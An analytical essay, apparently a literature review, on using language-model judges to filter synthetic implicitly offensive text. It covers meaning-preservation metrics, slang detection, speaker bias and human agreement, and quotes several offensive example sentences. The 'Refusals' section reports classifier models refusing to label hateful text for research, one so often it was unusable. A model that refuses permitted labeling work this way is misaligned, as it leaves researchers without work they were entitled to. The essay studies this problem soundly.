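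The embedding measure correlated better with people's judgments than any of the prompted judges did in Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, German, Hindi and Ukrainian. The exceptions were English, Russian and Spanish.

However, this measure had information that the judges didn't. It is a weighted sum of two cosine similarities:

0.4 × similarity(source, rewrite) + 0.6 × similarity(rewrite, human reference)

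More than half of the score depends on a detoxified version that a person wrote. A filter has no such version to use. K/DA's developers, for example, need a model to generate offensive versions of neutral sentences because they don't have a human-written one for every sentence.

Protasov and colleagues also tested the plain similarity between source and rewrite, which a filter could use because it needs no human reference. To their surprise, it had the highest correlation of all the automatic measures in Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, German and Hindi. They didn't plot it against the prompted judges. But if the two comparisons cover similar outputs, it presumably beat the judges in those five languages, because it beat the weighted measure, which beat the judges. The human reference therefore doesn't explain why the judges did worse, except perhaps in Ukrainian.

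### Why the results differ

One explanation is that the two studies tested different errors. Protasov and colleagues used ordinary system outputs, and Pauli and colleagues had also found that similarity measures work well on such data. Both studies computed cosine similarity with the same embedding model, LaBSE. In Pauli and colleagues' results, this measure's correlation fell from 0.62 on ordinary outputs to 0.01 on planted errors, so the choice of data alone can determine whether a measure is useful.

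Some of the other results from the nine languages fit this explanation. ChrF, which only compares short strings of characters with those in the human reference, did surprisingly well at judging whether content was preserved in Arabic, German and Ukrainian. Protasov and colleagues suggest that systems often detoxified a sentence by replacing a word or two. If good rewrites are nearly copies, software can find probable bad ones by looking for large differences from the original, without understanding either sentence. Protasov and colleagues also suspect that the human annotators favoured rewrites that closely mirrored the source, in which case the embedding measure was partly matching the annotators' bias.

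The type of error explains why similarity did well, but not why the judges did poorly. On Pauli and colleagues' ordinary outputs, Llama 3 did slightly better on average than cosine similarity (0.64 against 0.62) and scored lower on only one of the five datasets. If the type of error were the only cause, Protasov and colleagues' judges should also have roughly matched the embedding measure.

The prompts probably account for some of the difference. Pauli and colleagues named the intended style change and requested a score from 1 to 5. Protasov and colleagues only asked whether two texts mean the same, yes or no, and didn't mention that the second was supposed to be less toxic. One of the two examples in their prompt pairs a sentence calling a political party "a gang of idiots" with "They just dont know their stuff", with "no" as the correct answer. A judge could infer that softening an insult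 changes the meaning, and would then reject the rewrites it should accept. The second text also no longer mentions the party, so the example doesn't make clear which difference matters.

Fine-tuning seems to have worked better than prompting. Protasov and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on human labels for the outputs of the other 14 systems. Its meaning scores had the highest or nearly the highest correlation with human judgments in every language except Spanish and Ukrainian. A small model can evidently learn to apply these annotators' standard, which suggests that the prompted models had trouble identifying it.

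Weak language skills are a less convincing explanation. The judges lost even in Chinese and German, for which language models have plenty of training data. The same judges also did well on toxicity, where annotators had marked whether the original or the rewrite was more toxic, or neither. Protasov and colleagues compared the judges with a toxicity classifier whose score took account of the source, the rewrite and the human reference. Including the source and reference had improved the classifier in every language except English, yet it beat all the prompted judges only in Chinese, and GPT-4.1 mini did well throughout. A model that can tell which of two Amharic sentences is more toxic presumably understands much of both.

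The toxicity result may not be stable, though. Nearly every judge beat the classifier on the Russian part of the main dataset. But on a separate Russian dataset, with rewrites by 15 systems, the classifier beat both prompted models that Protasov and colleagues tried. They call this surprising and don't explain it. The best measure of meaning preservation on that separate dataset was a version of XCOMET, a network built to evaluate translations, which also relies on a human reference.

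### Which test is closer to a filter's job?

K/DA's candidates include errors of both types. The insult about Chanel cream has little in common with the remark that prompted it, so a similarity measure would probably reject it. The wish for a sister is much more like a planted error, since it changes only a few words. A similarity cut-off high enough to exclude it would also exclude many faithful insults with bolder wording. The evidence clearly favours a prompted judge for candidates like the wish for a sister.

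Neither study tested K/DA's biggest problem, a candidate rewrite that replies to its source instead of restating it. The errors Pauli and colleagues planted change facts within a sentence but don't turn a statement into a reply. A reply can keep the topic, the people and most of the vocabulary, so to recognise one, a model has to notice that the speaker has changed. A correlation of 0.82 on swapped and missing details doesn't show that a model can do that.

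Similarity measures are also likely to become less useful as the models that write candidates improve. *A Study on Manual and Automatic Evaluation for Text Style Transfer* (Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues, 2022) found only a weak correlation between automatic measures and human judgments of detoxification, and its strength depended on the type of model that wrote the text. The measures tended to be less reliable for better models. That makes sense if weak models make obvious errors, while strong models write fluent sentences with one wrong detail.

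More recent evidence favours judges. Jangra and de Wynter (2026), in *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, tested 32 measures in ten languages on a related task, rewriting one text in the style of another. Prompted judges' ratings correlated with people's significantly better than the other types of measure did, including on factual accuracy, which here meant not inventing content. But Jangra and de Wynter argue that correlation is a poor way to compare measures, partly because it is sensitive to lopsided ratings. When nearly every rewrite has the same rating, the correlation depends on a handful of bad ones. Their own ratings for invented content are lopsided, averaging 0.58 overall and only 0.07 in Korean on a scale from 0 (none) to 4.

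They propose a different comparison, which first fits each measure to the human scale and then uses it to predict the ratings of texts it wasn't fitted to. They report its accuracy relative to that of always predicting the average rating and to the level at which people agree with one another. By this comparison, simple word-based and embedding measures captured style at least as well as the strongest prompted judges. A filter's developer could similarly have people label a few hundred candidates and use those labels to choose a similarity cut-off. That would improve the cut-off, but it couldn't separate faithful from unfaithful candidates with the same similarity score.

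The judges in the planted-error and nine-language tests date from 2024 and early 2025. Models have improved a lot since then, so the results probably understate what a current judge could do with the same prompts, while LaBSE's scores will stay the same.

### When does an insulting rewrite still say the same thing?

A better model doesn't help when the instructions don't determine the right answer, as is often the case with insults. Pauli and colleagues told their annotators that a rewrite shouldn't drop, invent or confuse facts "except where necessary to achieve the requested change." A rewrite rarely needs a new fact to make a message formal, but it often needs one to make a neutral sentence contemptuous without abusive words, because the contempt has to come from something the sentence states or implies about someone.

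How much a rewrite needs to add depends on the kind of implicit offensiveness. Disguised swearing adds the least. In one of Jeon and colleagues' pairs, the offensive version adds altered profanity to "I hate all the snow, hail, and rain" without changing the speaker's complaint about the weather.

Slang is harder to classify. In another pair, the rewrite of "I guess women really like receiving flowers" refers to women by a slang name that casts them as gold-diggers. If the name is only a rude word for Korean women in general, the claim is more or less the same. If it refers only to women who are supposedly gold-diggers, the rewrite makes a different claim about a smaller group. Neither a reader nor a model can tell which is meant from the sentence alone.

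Rewrites that use mockery change the source's meaning the most. Jeon and colleagues list as correctly accepted a pair in which "Why are you sick right now?" becomes a question about whether the person is having her period, which replaces a request for a reason with a guess at one. Even the Rummikub jibe partly reverses its source, because "yes" is a boast in reply to "are you good at Rummikub?" but not in reply to the jibe.

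Jeon and colleagues' scoring guide handles these cases by exempting added words that contribute to toxicity. Without such a rule, almost no implicit insult would pass. But the exemption treats an accusation as merely a matter of tone. The insinuation about the well-paid wife, for example, is a new claim that could be false. If a real commenter had posted that rewrite, the insinuation might have been the whole point, and a moderator might reasonably consider it part of the content.

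Protasov and colleagues' prompt sets a different standard, as its example about a political party shows. In K/DA's direction, from neutral to offensive, the example turns a statement that the party doesn't know its stuff into one that it is a gang of idiots. This pair would probably pass under K/DA's guide, because the added abuse contributes to the toxicity, but it fails under Protasov and colleagues' prompt. Two competent judges could therefore give opposite verdicts on the same pair by following their instructions, and we couldn't infer much about either judge's ability from a low correlation with annotators who had followed other instructions.

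A judge could also draw the line based on what the data is for. A detoxification model receives only the offensive sentence and has to produce the neutral one, so the judge could check whether a person given only the offensive sentence could write something close to the source. The insinuation about the wife passes, since removing it leaves a remark that she earns a lot. The question about being sick fails, because a polite version would still be a question about the person's period. The complaint about obnoxious men also fails, because nobody who read it would guess that the source had left the cause unstated.

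Disguised swear words and slang names would usually pass this test, because the swear words can be removed without changing the rest of the sentence and the slang names often have a neutral equivalent. Mockery would fail much more often, because the joke tends to replace part of the original statement. A strict filter based on this test would fill the dataset with disguised profanity and discard many of the insults that are hardest for other software to detect. K/DA's looser filter already lowered average implicit offensiveness while it raised consistency.

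Some researchers doubt that style and content can be separated at all. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of how to detect machine-written Russian, describes the question as contested and cites experiments in which neural networks failed to separate the two. Pauli and colleagues accept only that a radical change of style may lose some content, and argue that this loss should count less than an error unrelated to the style. Their own faithful rewrite of the presidents' lunch adds that the two men are strengthening important ties, which the source doesn't mention.

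The older dataset they tested that is closest to this problem contains Yelp reviews that systems had rewritten from positive to negative or the reverse. Changing a reviewer's opinion of a restaurant changes much of what the review says, just as an insult changes what a sentence says about its target. Llama 3's correlation with human judgments was lowest on this dataset, at 0.36, compared with 0.53 for BERTScore. Three other wordings of the prompt lowered it further, to as little as 0.17. On the planted errors, the same four prompts all gave correlations between 0.80 and 0.83. The prompt's wording mattered a great deal when the judge had to decide how much of the change was style, but hardly at all when the rewrite had a definite mistake in it.

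## Can a model tell whether a sentence is implicitly offensive?

To judge whether meaning is preserved, a model compares two sentences that are both in its prompt. Judging whether a sentence is insulting without being openly abusive is harder in one respect, because much of the insult depends on what readers know about a word, a group of people or the speaker, and that knowledge isn't in the text.

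### What a judge needs to know

*Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026), a study of how to detect implicit hate speech, sorts implicitly hateful sentences by the information they require. A judge can classify some from their surface meaning. Others hide their target, and a third group makes sense only with context that the text leaves out.

*ToxiFrench* (2025) includes a comment with a hidden target: "No more expensive than teachers and Swedes." In some French online circles, "Swedes" is a sarcastic name for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. GPT-4o mini explained the comment as a comparison of prices. A person who didn't know this meaning would probably have made the same mistake.

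Recognizing irony requires guessing what the writer really thinks. *From Ground Trust to Truth* (2025), a study of Korean political comments, includes the remark "They're so 'brilliant' it's terrifying for our future." Taken literally, "brilliant" is a compliment.

How offensive a sentence is also depends on who says it. "Are you a total troll at Rummikub?" is teasing from a sister and ruder from a stranger. K/DA's candidates have no speaker, so the filter has to judge them as if anyone could have written them.

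Some of this knowledge can go into the prompt. In *LLM-C3MOD* (2025), a model received a note on a Korean slang word before judging a comment that used it. The word combines "nation" and "methamphetamine" and mocks excessive patriotism. The model labelled the comment offensive, but this single example doesn't show that it needed the note to do so.

The prompt for K/DA's tone filter includes the neutral source, so the model can compare the two texts. If an odd word has replaced an ordinary one, the change is a clue that the new word carries an implied meaning. Most of the tests below gave the model only one text, so the filter's task may be somewhat easier than those tests.

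### Slang and training dates

In K/DA's sample of 1,000 forum comments, community slang and disguised profanity made up 64% of the implicitly offensive comments and about a third of all the offensive ones. The true share may be higher, because GPT-4 Turbo sorted the comments and would probably have labelled any insult it missed as neutral.

A model learns slang from its training data, so it can't have learned a term coined after that data ends. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Chinese phrase "spring mountain philosophy", which appeared in February 2024 as a jibe at people who scheme against the common good. The training data of Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, ends in October 2023. Given a sentence with the phrase, the model invented a meaning for it and misjudged the sentence.

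Cui and colleagues collected 974 terms that look harmless but have acquired a toxic use. "Android", for example, can mean a low-class person, as opposed to someone who owns an Apple phone. They tested models on 490 toxic sentences containing such terms and 134 harmless sentences containing new slang. A separate set of 368 sentences contained no new slang.

| Model | Toxic sentences with new slang detected | Accuracy on sentences without new slang |
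|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.5% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.0% | 92.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 85.8% | 92.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to use web search | 92.9% | 93.2% |

The models perform almost identically on ordinary sentences but very differently on new slang. A developer who tested a filter only on familiar insults would learn almost nothing about how it handles recent ones.

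Cui and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how recent the models' knowledge is. The Qwen results partly support this, since Qwen3-8B detected 15 points more than the older and only slightly smaller Qwen2.5-7B. But Qwen2.5-72B, which is from the same generation as Qwen2.5-7B, also detected 15 points more than the smaller model. Larger models apparently retain more of the rare words in their training data, so recency is only part of the explanation.

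Web search also contributed less than the table suggests. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same examples without search, it still detected 87.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training, which probably taught the model to treat harmless-looking words as possibly offensive. Search helped most with terms unfamiliar to the original model, raising detection from 85.2% to 94.1%. It also corrected some of the model's explanations. For example, the term "ice deep underground" sounds like the Chinese for "mentally ill". Without search, the model correctly called the sentence toxic but wrongly explained that the term mocked emotionally detached people.

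Even the older models rarely labeled harmless sentences with new slang as offensive. GPT-4o's overall accuracy on the slang sentences was 65.3%, which is possible only if it classified nearly all of the 134 harmless ones correctly and its mistakes were almost all missed insults.

Forum slang is probably harder to judge than the terms in this test. Cui and colleagues included a term only if its toxic sense appeared on the first page of search results, but much of the slang that K/DA targets is obscure outside a particular community.

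K/DA gives GPT-4 Turbo recent forum comments when the model writes candidates but not when it filters them, so a candidate can contain a new insult copied from those comments. If the insult isn't in GPT-4 Turbo's training data, the filter can judge it only by comparing the candidate with the source. An obvious improvement would be to give the filter the same comments or a short glossary.

### Early tests: missed insults and false alarms

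*Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2023) tested ChatGPT in January 2023, soon after its release, on 795 tweets that annotators had labelled as implicitly hateful. For each tweet, the paper combined ChatGPT's answers from three separate chats. ChatGPT classified 636 of the tweets (80%) as hateful and 146 as not hateful. For the other 13, the combined answer was uncertain.

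Huang and colleagues then showed crowd workers the 159 tweets on which ChatGPT had disagreed with the labels. The workers' average rating was −0.41 on a scale from −1 (not hateful) to 1 (hateful), so they leaned towards ChatGPT's view. When they also read ChatGPT's explanation, the average fell to −0.52. When they read a human-written statement of what the tweet implied, it rose to 0.29. The workers' judgments evidently depended a great deal on what they were told the tweets implied.

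This result is less favourable to ChatGPT than it looks. Every tweet in the test carried a "hateful" label, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, and the test couldn't detect false alarms. The crowd workers also never rated the 636 tweets that ChatGPT had called hateful. They might have found many of those harmless too. In that case, a stricter standard for calling a tweet hateful than the original annotators used could explain their ratings better than agreement with ChatGPT would.

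One tweet in the study named a far-right group and asked whether "identitarianism" had a better future than the "alt right" label. ChatGPT's three answers were "unclear", "yes" and "no". Two of them identified the group as white supremacist but reached different verdicts, so recognizing the target or the reference isn't enough to decide whether a question about it is hateful.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Go To Extremes*, added the missing harmless examples. They tested three models on three English datasets, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless statements, after removing statements that contained profanity. They reported precision, the share of flagged statements that really were hateful, and recall, the share of hateful statements that the model flagged. Because the two classes were the same size, these figures also give the share of harmless statements that a model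 flagged:

recall × (1 − precision) / precision

The table shows the results for a plain yes-or-no prompt on 1,200 statements from Latent Hatred, the dataset that Huang and colleagues had used.

| Model | Hateful statements missed | Harmless statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37% | 20% |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% | 46% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 17% | 61% |

The two models that missed the fewest insults did so partly by flagging too much, including about half of the harmless statements. Zhang and colleagues traced the false alarms to mentions of certain groups and topics. One harmless statement was a news headline about vandals who had targeted the home of black women, which reports hostility without expressing it. On ToxiGen, whose harmless statements rarely combine a sensitive group with a sensitive topic, GPT-3.5 Turbo raised no false alarms with any of the five prompts tested.

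An unreliable model could still be a useful judge if its confidence scores were lower for wrong answers, because people could then check the answers with low scores. Zhang and colleagues measured confidence in three ways. They asked the model for a percentage, counted how often it repeated an answer when the prompt changed, and looked at the probability it assigned to the answer word. With each method, the scores fell in a narrow range that hardly changed between easy and hard datasets. On Latent Hatred, Llama 2's stated confidence was mostly between 70% and 80%, while its answer probabilities were mostly above 90%. Right and wrong answers received similar scores.

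The stated percentages may partly reflect the prompt, whose six worked examples gave confidence levels of 60%, 70% or 90%, with an average of 73%. Llama 2 may have copied that pattern. Answer probabilities were more useful than the general conclusion suggests. On ToxiGen, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one about 96% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure was only 67% on Latent Hatred, where the model made the most mistakes and its confidence was least informative.

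### Tests of newer models

Models have improved since then, but in tests, models from 2025 still detect implicit offence less reliably than open abuse. *Harm or Humor* (2026) tested whether models could detect harmful jokes, including ones in English and Arabic videos. GPT-5 Pro found 73.8% of the explicit cases and 61.2% of the implicit ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on implicit cases, at 66.7%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, had a slightly lower overall score, apparently because it was more permissive with ambiguous material. These figures don't transfer directly to single sentences, because a model judging a video must also interpret pictures and speech.

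Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *ParsHate*, had three native speakers label 10,000 Persian tweets from 2013 to 2022. The annotators marked 31% as hateful, and 7% of those as implicitly hateful. GPT-5, without any training on the tweets, reached an F1 score of 68 (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 100). A version of Llama 3 that Bokaei and colleagues had trained on the dataset scored 79 overall, with 84 on explicit hate but only about 4 on implicit hate. It had few implicitly hateful tweets to learn from, which is a good argument for building datasets like K/DA.

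Bokaei and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 recognises implicit hate better than the trained Llama 3, but their published figures don't show this. They compare the share of missed hate that was implicit, which was 22% for GPT-5 and 31% for Llama 3. That share can also fall because a model misses more explicit hate. GPT-5's recall was 68%, against 79% for Llama 3. If those figures apply to hateful tweets alone, then out of every 100 hateful tweets, GPT-5 missed 32, of which 7 were implicit, and Llama 3 missed 21, of which 6 or 7 were implicit. Only about 7 of every 100 hateful tweets were implicit. The calculation is rough, since the reported recall appears to average over hateful and harmless tweets.

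GPT-5 also flagged harmless metaphors as hateful, and it was poor at identifying targets. It listed gender as a target for 80% of the tweets that attacked people for their gender, but only 22% of the tweets for which it listed gender were such attacks.

The hardest tweets for the trained models relied on cultural or historical references. One asks a group of clerics what colour of rope they would prefer. None of its words is abusive, and only a reader who connects the rope with hanging will recognise the threat. Human annotators also agreed least on this type of tweet, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43.

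The contrast with Gemini 3 Flash's 92% on Chinese slang probably reflects differences between the tasks as well as the models. A model can learn a slang word's dictionary meaning and apply it in any sentence, but it has to work out a historical allusion from the whole statement each time. If so, training dates and glossaries will help a filter much more with slang than with mockery.

Models may be better at comparing the offensiveness of two sentences than at judging one on its own. The judges that Protasov and colleagues tested in nine languages did fairly well at deciding which of two texts was more toxic. A filter could likewise check whether a candidate is ruder than its source, though that wouldn't show whether it is rude enough.

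### Seventeen models and Bangla hate speech

*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models on 5,000 Bangla social media comments. Half were harmless, and the rest each belonged to one of five classes, such as violence or propaganda. The models were mostly older than GPT-5 and included GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's o1 and several versions of Llama and Gemini. Hasan and colleagues concluded that none of them was a human-like annotator, which required a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.85 with the human labels. This standard was strict, since the annotators of the Persian tweets reached a kappa of only 0.69 with one another on the simpler question of whether a tweet was hateful.

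They also report that larger models weren't reliably better. Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion parameters, had a kappa of about 0.68, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they estimate to be nearly three times as large, had about 0.22. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the two models come from different companies and periods. The size estimate is also uncertain, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-3.5 Turbo's size.

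Larger models usually did better than smaller ones in the same family. On comments judged under the identity "female", DeepSeek R1 had a kappa of 0.36 with 8 billion parameters and 0.73 with 70 billion. Llama's kappa rose from 0.04 at 3 billion parameters to 0.73 at 8 billion, but only to 0.75 at 70 billion. A developer can't choose a filter by comparing the sizes of unrelated models, and beyond a certain point a larger version of the same model may add little.

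Hasan and colleagues told each model that it was an annotator with a particular identity, such as female or journalist, and then repeated the task with the opposite identity. An unbiased model should give the same labels both times. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 31% of its labels between "journalist" and "not journalist", while Qwen 2.5 changed fewer than 1% between "female" and "not female".

But stable labels can still be poor. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model also changed fewer than 1% of its labels between those two identities, yet it agreed with people hardly more than expected by chance (kappa = 0.04).

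Hasan and colleagues also had the models explain their labels, and measured how similar the explanations were to human ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo's explanations had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 to the human ones, even though most of its labels didn't match the human labels. They take this as a warning that a model can justify a wrong label convincingly. If explanations for wrong labels score 0.97, cosine similarity also barely separates right explanations from wrong ones, just as it failed to separate faithful rewrites from faulty ones in Pauli and colleagues' test.

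### When the speaker's ethnicity changes the verdict

In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) varied the speaker instead of the annotator. They took 3,000 English sentences, 600 of them hateful, and asked four models whether each was hateful. Then they attributed the sentences to British, Indian, Singaporean, Jamaican and African-American speakers, as in "The Indian person said", and counted how many answers changed. In a second version, they didn't name the ethnicity but had Llama 3 8B rewrite each sentence in a matching dialect.

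When an ethnicity was stated, GPT-4 Turbo changed about 2% of its verdicts and Llama 3 8B changed between 12% and 24%. Dialect had a larger effect on three of the four models. With dialect, GPT-4 Turbo changed 8% to 11% of its verdicts and GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 20% to 23%. The larger and newer models changed fewer verdicts in both cases.

The dialect figures probably overstate the bias, because a rewrite can change more than the dialect. In one published example, the British version turned a threat to shoot some children into a suggestion that "a good ol' fashioned British bashing" would sort them out. Llama 3 8B no longer labelled the sentence hateful. The new label may be wrong, but the threat had changed along with the dialect. In effect, Malik and colleagues needed a filter to check that each rewrite kept its meaning. They checked a random sample by hand and judged that the rewrites preserved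 the meaning.

A model isn't always wrong to change its verdict when the speaker's ethnicity changes. A joke about a group can be self-mockery when a member tells it and contempt when an outsider does. But ethnicity should make no difference for sentences that don't concern the speaker's group.

K/DA doesn't specify a speaker to its filter, so the dialect result is more relevant. Forum slang, like dialect, suggests who is talking. A filter might accept a harmless candidate because it sounds like a forum known for abuse, or reject an insult because it is written in unfamiliar grammar.

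### Which mistakes matter to a filter?

When a moderator misses an insult, it stays online, and when they raise a false alarm, an innocent comment is removed. The same mistakes have the opposite effects in a filter that collects offensive text, which discards the insults it misses (false rejections) and keeps the innocent sentences it flags (false acceptances).

If 300 of 1,000 candidate sentences are implicitly offensive, a filter with GPT-3.5 Turbo's error rates from the yes-or-no test above would keep about 188 of them along with 138 harmless ones, so 42% of the finished data would be wrong. With Mixtral's rates, it would keep 250 offensive sentences and 428 harmless ones, and 63% would be wrong. Mixtral would be the better choice for a moderator who wants to miss nothing, but it would be much worse at filtering synthetic data.

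False alarms about harmless mentions of groups are therefore the mistake that most harms the data's accuracy, and they are a plausible risk for K/DA. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) found that political themes had the strongest association with models' false alarms, and that GPT-4 Turbo had sharper stereotypes of this kind than less advanced models. K/DA's tone prompt lists politics among the grounds for disparagement, and some of its forum comments come from a page about a politician. The filter could accept a bland remark about a party as offensive because of its topic. The neutral source should reduce this risk, since it will usually mention the same party.

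If the filter misses insults at random, the developer can replace them by generating more candidates. But if the filter can't detect a particular coded insult, it may reject nearly every candidate that depends on it, and generating more won't help. The dataset would then contain only insults the model can already detect, whereas K/DA was meant to capture newer ones.

K/DA's own figures can't reveal this problem. The candidates that its tone filter rejected seem to have had very low scores for implicit offensiveness, but GPT-4 Turbo did both the filtering and the scoring. If it missed a new insult when filtering, it would have missed it when scoring too, and given the candidate a 1. To find such cases, someone who knows the slang would have to read a sample of the rejected candidates. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that even some of their human raters didn't regularly come across this slang.

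A filter can also confuse implicit with explicit offence. Most of the tests above don't measure this, because they only check whether a model can identify hateful text. Researchers also define the boundary differently. In K/DA's sample, about half of the offensive comments were implicit, compared with 7% of the hateful Persian tweets. Much of that gap may come from K/DA's wider definition. If we count only mockery as implicit, the share in K/DA's sample drops to 18%. In the Bangla study, the smallest model from each family improved most when Hasan and colleagues removed the "offensive" class, which overlapped with neighbouring classes.

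This mistake does the least harm, because a pair with an openly abusive sentence still shows a detoxification model what to remove. It is also the easiest to prevent, because software with a simple word list can reject any candidate that contains a correctly spelled swear word. Disguised spellings would get past the list, which is what the developer wants here.

### Refusals

Developers train many models to decline requests involving hateful material, and these models may refuse to label hateful sentences as well as to write them. Malik and colleagues tried to include Llama Guard, a model that Meta built to classify unsafe content, but it refused so often that they couldn't analyse its answers. For the other models, they had to add an instruction not to answer with "I cannot".

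The effect of a refusal depends on how the filtering program handles it. If the program keeps only candidates that receive an explicit "accept", every refusal becomes a rejection. Because a model is more likely to refuse the more offensive candidates, the data would become milder, while the retention rate would look like that of a strict filter. If the program instead discards only candidates that receive an explicit "reject", refusals become acceptances, and unchecked sentences enter the dataset. Batches make the problem worse, because one candidate can trigger a refusal that affects the rest. K/DA's meaning filter judges five candidates in one prompt, so a single refusal could leave all five without verdicts.

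A candidate can also be a refusal. When Malik and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write 15,000 dialect versions, 372 (2.5%) were refusals. A judge would probably label a polite refusal "not hateful". If the original sentence was hateful, this would count as a changed verdict, even though the speaker's dialect didn't cause the change.

Developers therefore need to detect refusals and count them separately. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), which had models edit social media posts, detected refusals with Llama 3.1 70B because it worked better than searching for typical refusal phrases. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that freely available detection tools perform much worse than commercial models.

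The opinion experiment then excluded all refusals from its analysis, which makes sense for studying the edits. A filter's developer can't simply do the same, because the excluded items would include some of the insults most important to the dataset. Sending the refused items to a second model or a person would recover them.

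## When can a model's labels replace human labels?

The tests above mostly treated human labels as correct and measured how often a model's labels differed from them. But people also disagree with one another, so no filter could match all of them. A developer needs to know whether the model's labels are about as good as those of the people who would otherwise do the labeling.

### The early claims

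Two papers from 2023 encouraged researchers to use models in place of people. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli had ChatGPT label tweets and news articles for features such as topic and stance. On average, it was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers, and each label cost less than a third of a cent. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?*, Chiang and Lee found that models gave higher ratings to the texts that human experts also rated higher. Jeon and colleagues cite Chiang and Lee when explaining why they let a model filter its own output.

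Neither result transfers easily to offensive rewrites. Gilardi and colleagues measured accuracy against trained annotators, and only on texts where those annotators agreed, which leaves out the hardest cases. They also reported that two runs of ChatGPT agreed more often than two trained annotators did, but a model can repeat a mistake in every run. Chiang and Lee's finding is about which texts get higher ratings, but a filter also needs a cut-off rating.

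In *LLMs Instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) later compared 11 models' labels with human labels on 20 datasets. The models were reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others, depending on the property being judged, how expert the human annotators were, and whether a person or a model had written the text. Bavaresco and colleagues concluded that researchers should validate a model against human judgments before relying on it. A model's good record on news topics is therefore weak evidence that it can recognise a veiled insult in Korean.

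### How K/DA checked its filters

Jeon and colleagues compared their filters' judgments with people's. They paid 15 native Korean speakers in their twenties and thirties, all university students or graduates, including five AI researchers. For each filter, they sampled 100 pairs of sentences and asked people to pick the sentence in each pair that better met the filter's criteria. Each pair presumably contained one sentence the filter had accepted and one it had rejected, since otherwise a choice could not match or contradict the filter.

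| | Meaning filter | Tone filter |
|---|---|---|
| Individual choices that matched GPT-4 Turbo | 86% | 90% |
| Majority choices that matched GPT-4 Turbo | 97% | 94% |
| Fleiss' kappa among the 15 people | 0.17 | 0.23 |

These figures look contradictory. If nearly everyone agrees with the model, they must also mostly agree with one another, yet a kappa of 0.17 is close to chance level.

Both can be true. If all 15 people judged every pair, as the majority votes suggest, and 86% of their choices matched GPT-4 Turbo's, then on a typical pair about 13 people picked the sentence it had accepted and two picked the other. There are 105 ways to choose two of the 15 people. In 78 of these, both people picked the accepted sentence, and in one, both picked the rejected sentence, so two people agree in 79 of 105 cases, or 75%. On some pairs only 12 people can have matched the model, which lowers the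 average to 74%. This is the lowest possible figure, because people would have agreed with one another more often if the mismatches were concentrated on a few difficult pairs.

Kappa can only be as low as 0.17 if chance agreement is very high. Solving the formula for the chance agreement, e, gives:

0.17 = (0.74 − e) / (1 − e), so e ≈ 0.69

With two possible answers, chance agreement reaches 0.69 when about 81% of answers fall into one category, because 0.81² + 0.19² ≈ 0.69. If the answers had been evenly split, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa at least 0.48. For the tone filter, the same calculation gives at least 81% agreement between two people and at least 86% of answers in one category. Its kappa would have been at least 0.61 if the answers had been evenly split.

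The answers may be lopsided because of how Jeon and colleagues coded them. If they recorded whether each person picked the first or the second sentence, and put the accepted sentence first about half the time, the answers should have been close to evenly split. They may instead have recorded whether each person picked the accepted or the rejected sentence. In that case, 86% of the answers fall into one category automatically, and chance agreement is 76%. A kappa of 0.17 then corresponds to 80% actual agreement between two people. Jeon and colleagues don't say how they coded the answers, but the second method fits all the published figures.

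The paper attributes the low kappas to differences in how much sarcasm or offence people perceive, and to some people not knowing the slang of particular communities. Both explanations are plausible for the tone filter. They explain less about the meaning filter, which had the lower kappa even though its judges only had to compare what two sentences said. The low kappas are therefore weak evidence that people can't agree on these tasks, and are probably due in good part to the lopsided answers.

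The majority vote contradicted the meaning filter on three pairs and the tone filter on six. On those nine pairs, most people preferred a sentence that GPT-4 Turbo had rejected. These are probably filter mistakes or real differences over the criteria, rather than random human error. If each person had slipped at random on 14% of the pairs, a majority of the 15 people would almost never have slipped on the same pair, and the majority vote should have matched GPT-4 Turbo on practically all 100 pairs. The tone filter had more of these disagreements even though individuals matched it more often.

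### What a forced choice conceals

A forced choice has no cut-off, so a match rate of 86% or 90% doesn't measure a filter's accuracy, which depends on how often the filter wrongly accepts or rejects examples.

Suppose a faulty meaning filter receives two candidates for "are you good at Rummikub?" It accepts "are you a total troll at chess?" and rejects "Better than you, which isn't saying much." Many people would pick the chess question as closer in meaning, since it at least asks about skill at a game. Their choice would count as agreement with the filter, so the results wouldn't show that it should have rejected both.

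False rejections are equally hard to detect. If the filter accepts "are you a total troll at Rummikub?" and rejects "are you as hopeless at Rummikub as everyone says?", people may well prefer the shorter question because it adds less. Their preference would also count as a match with the filter, even if they would have kept both.

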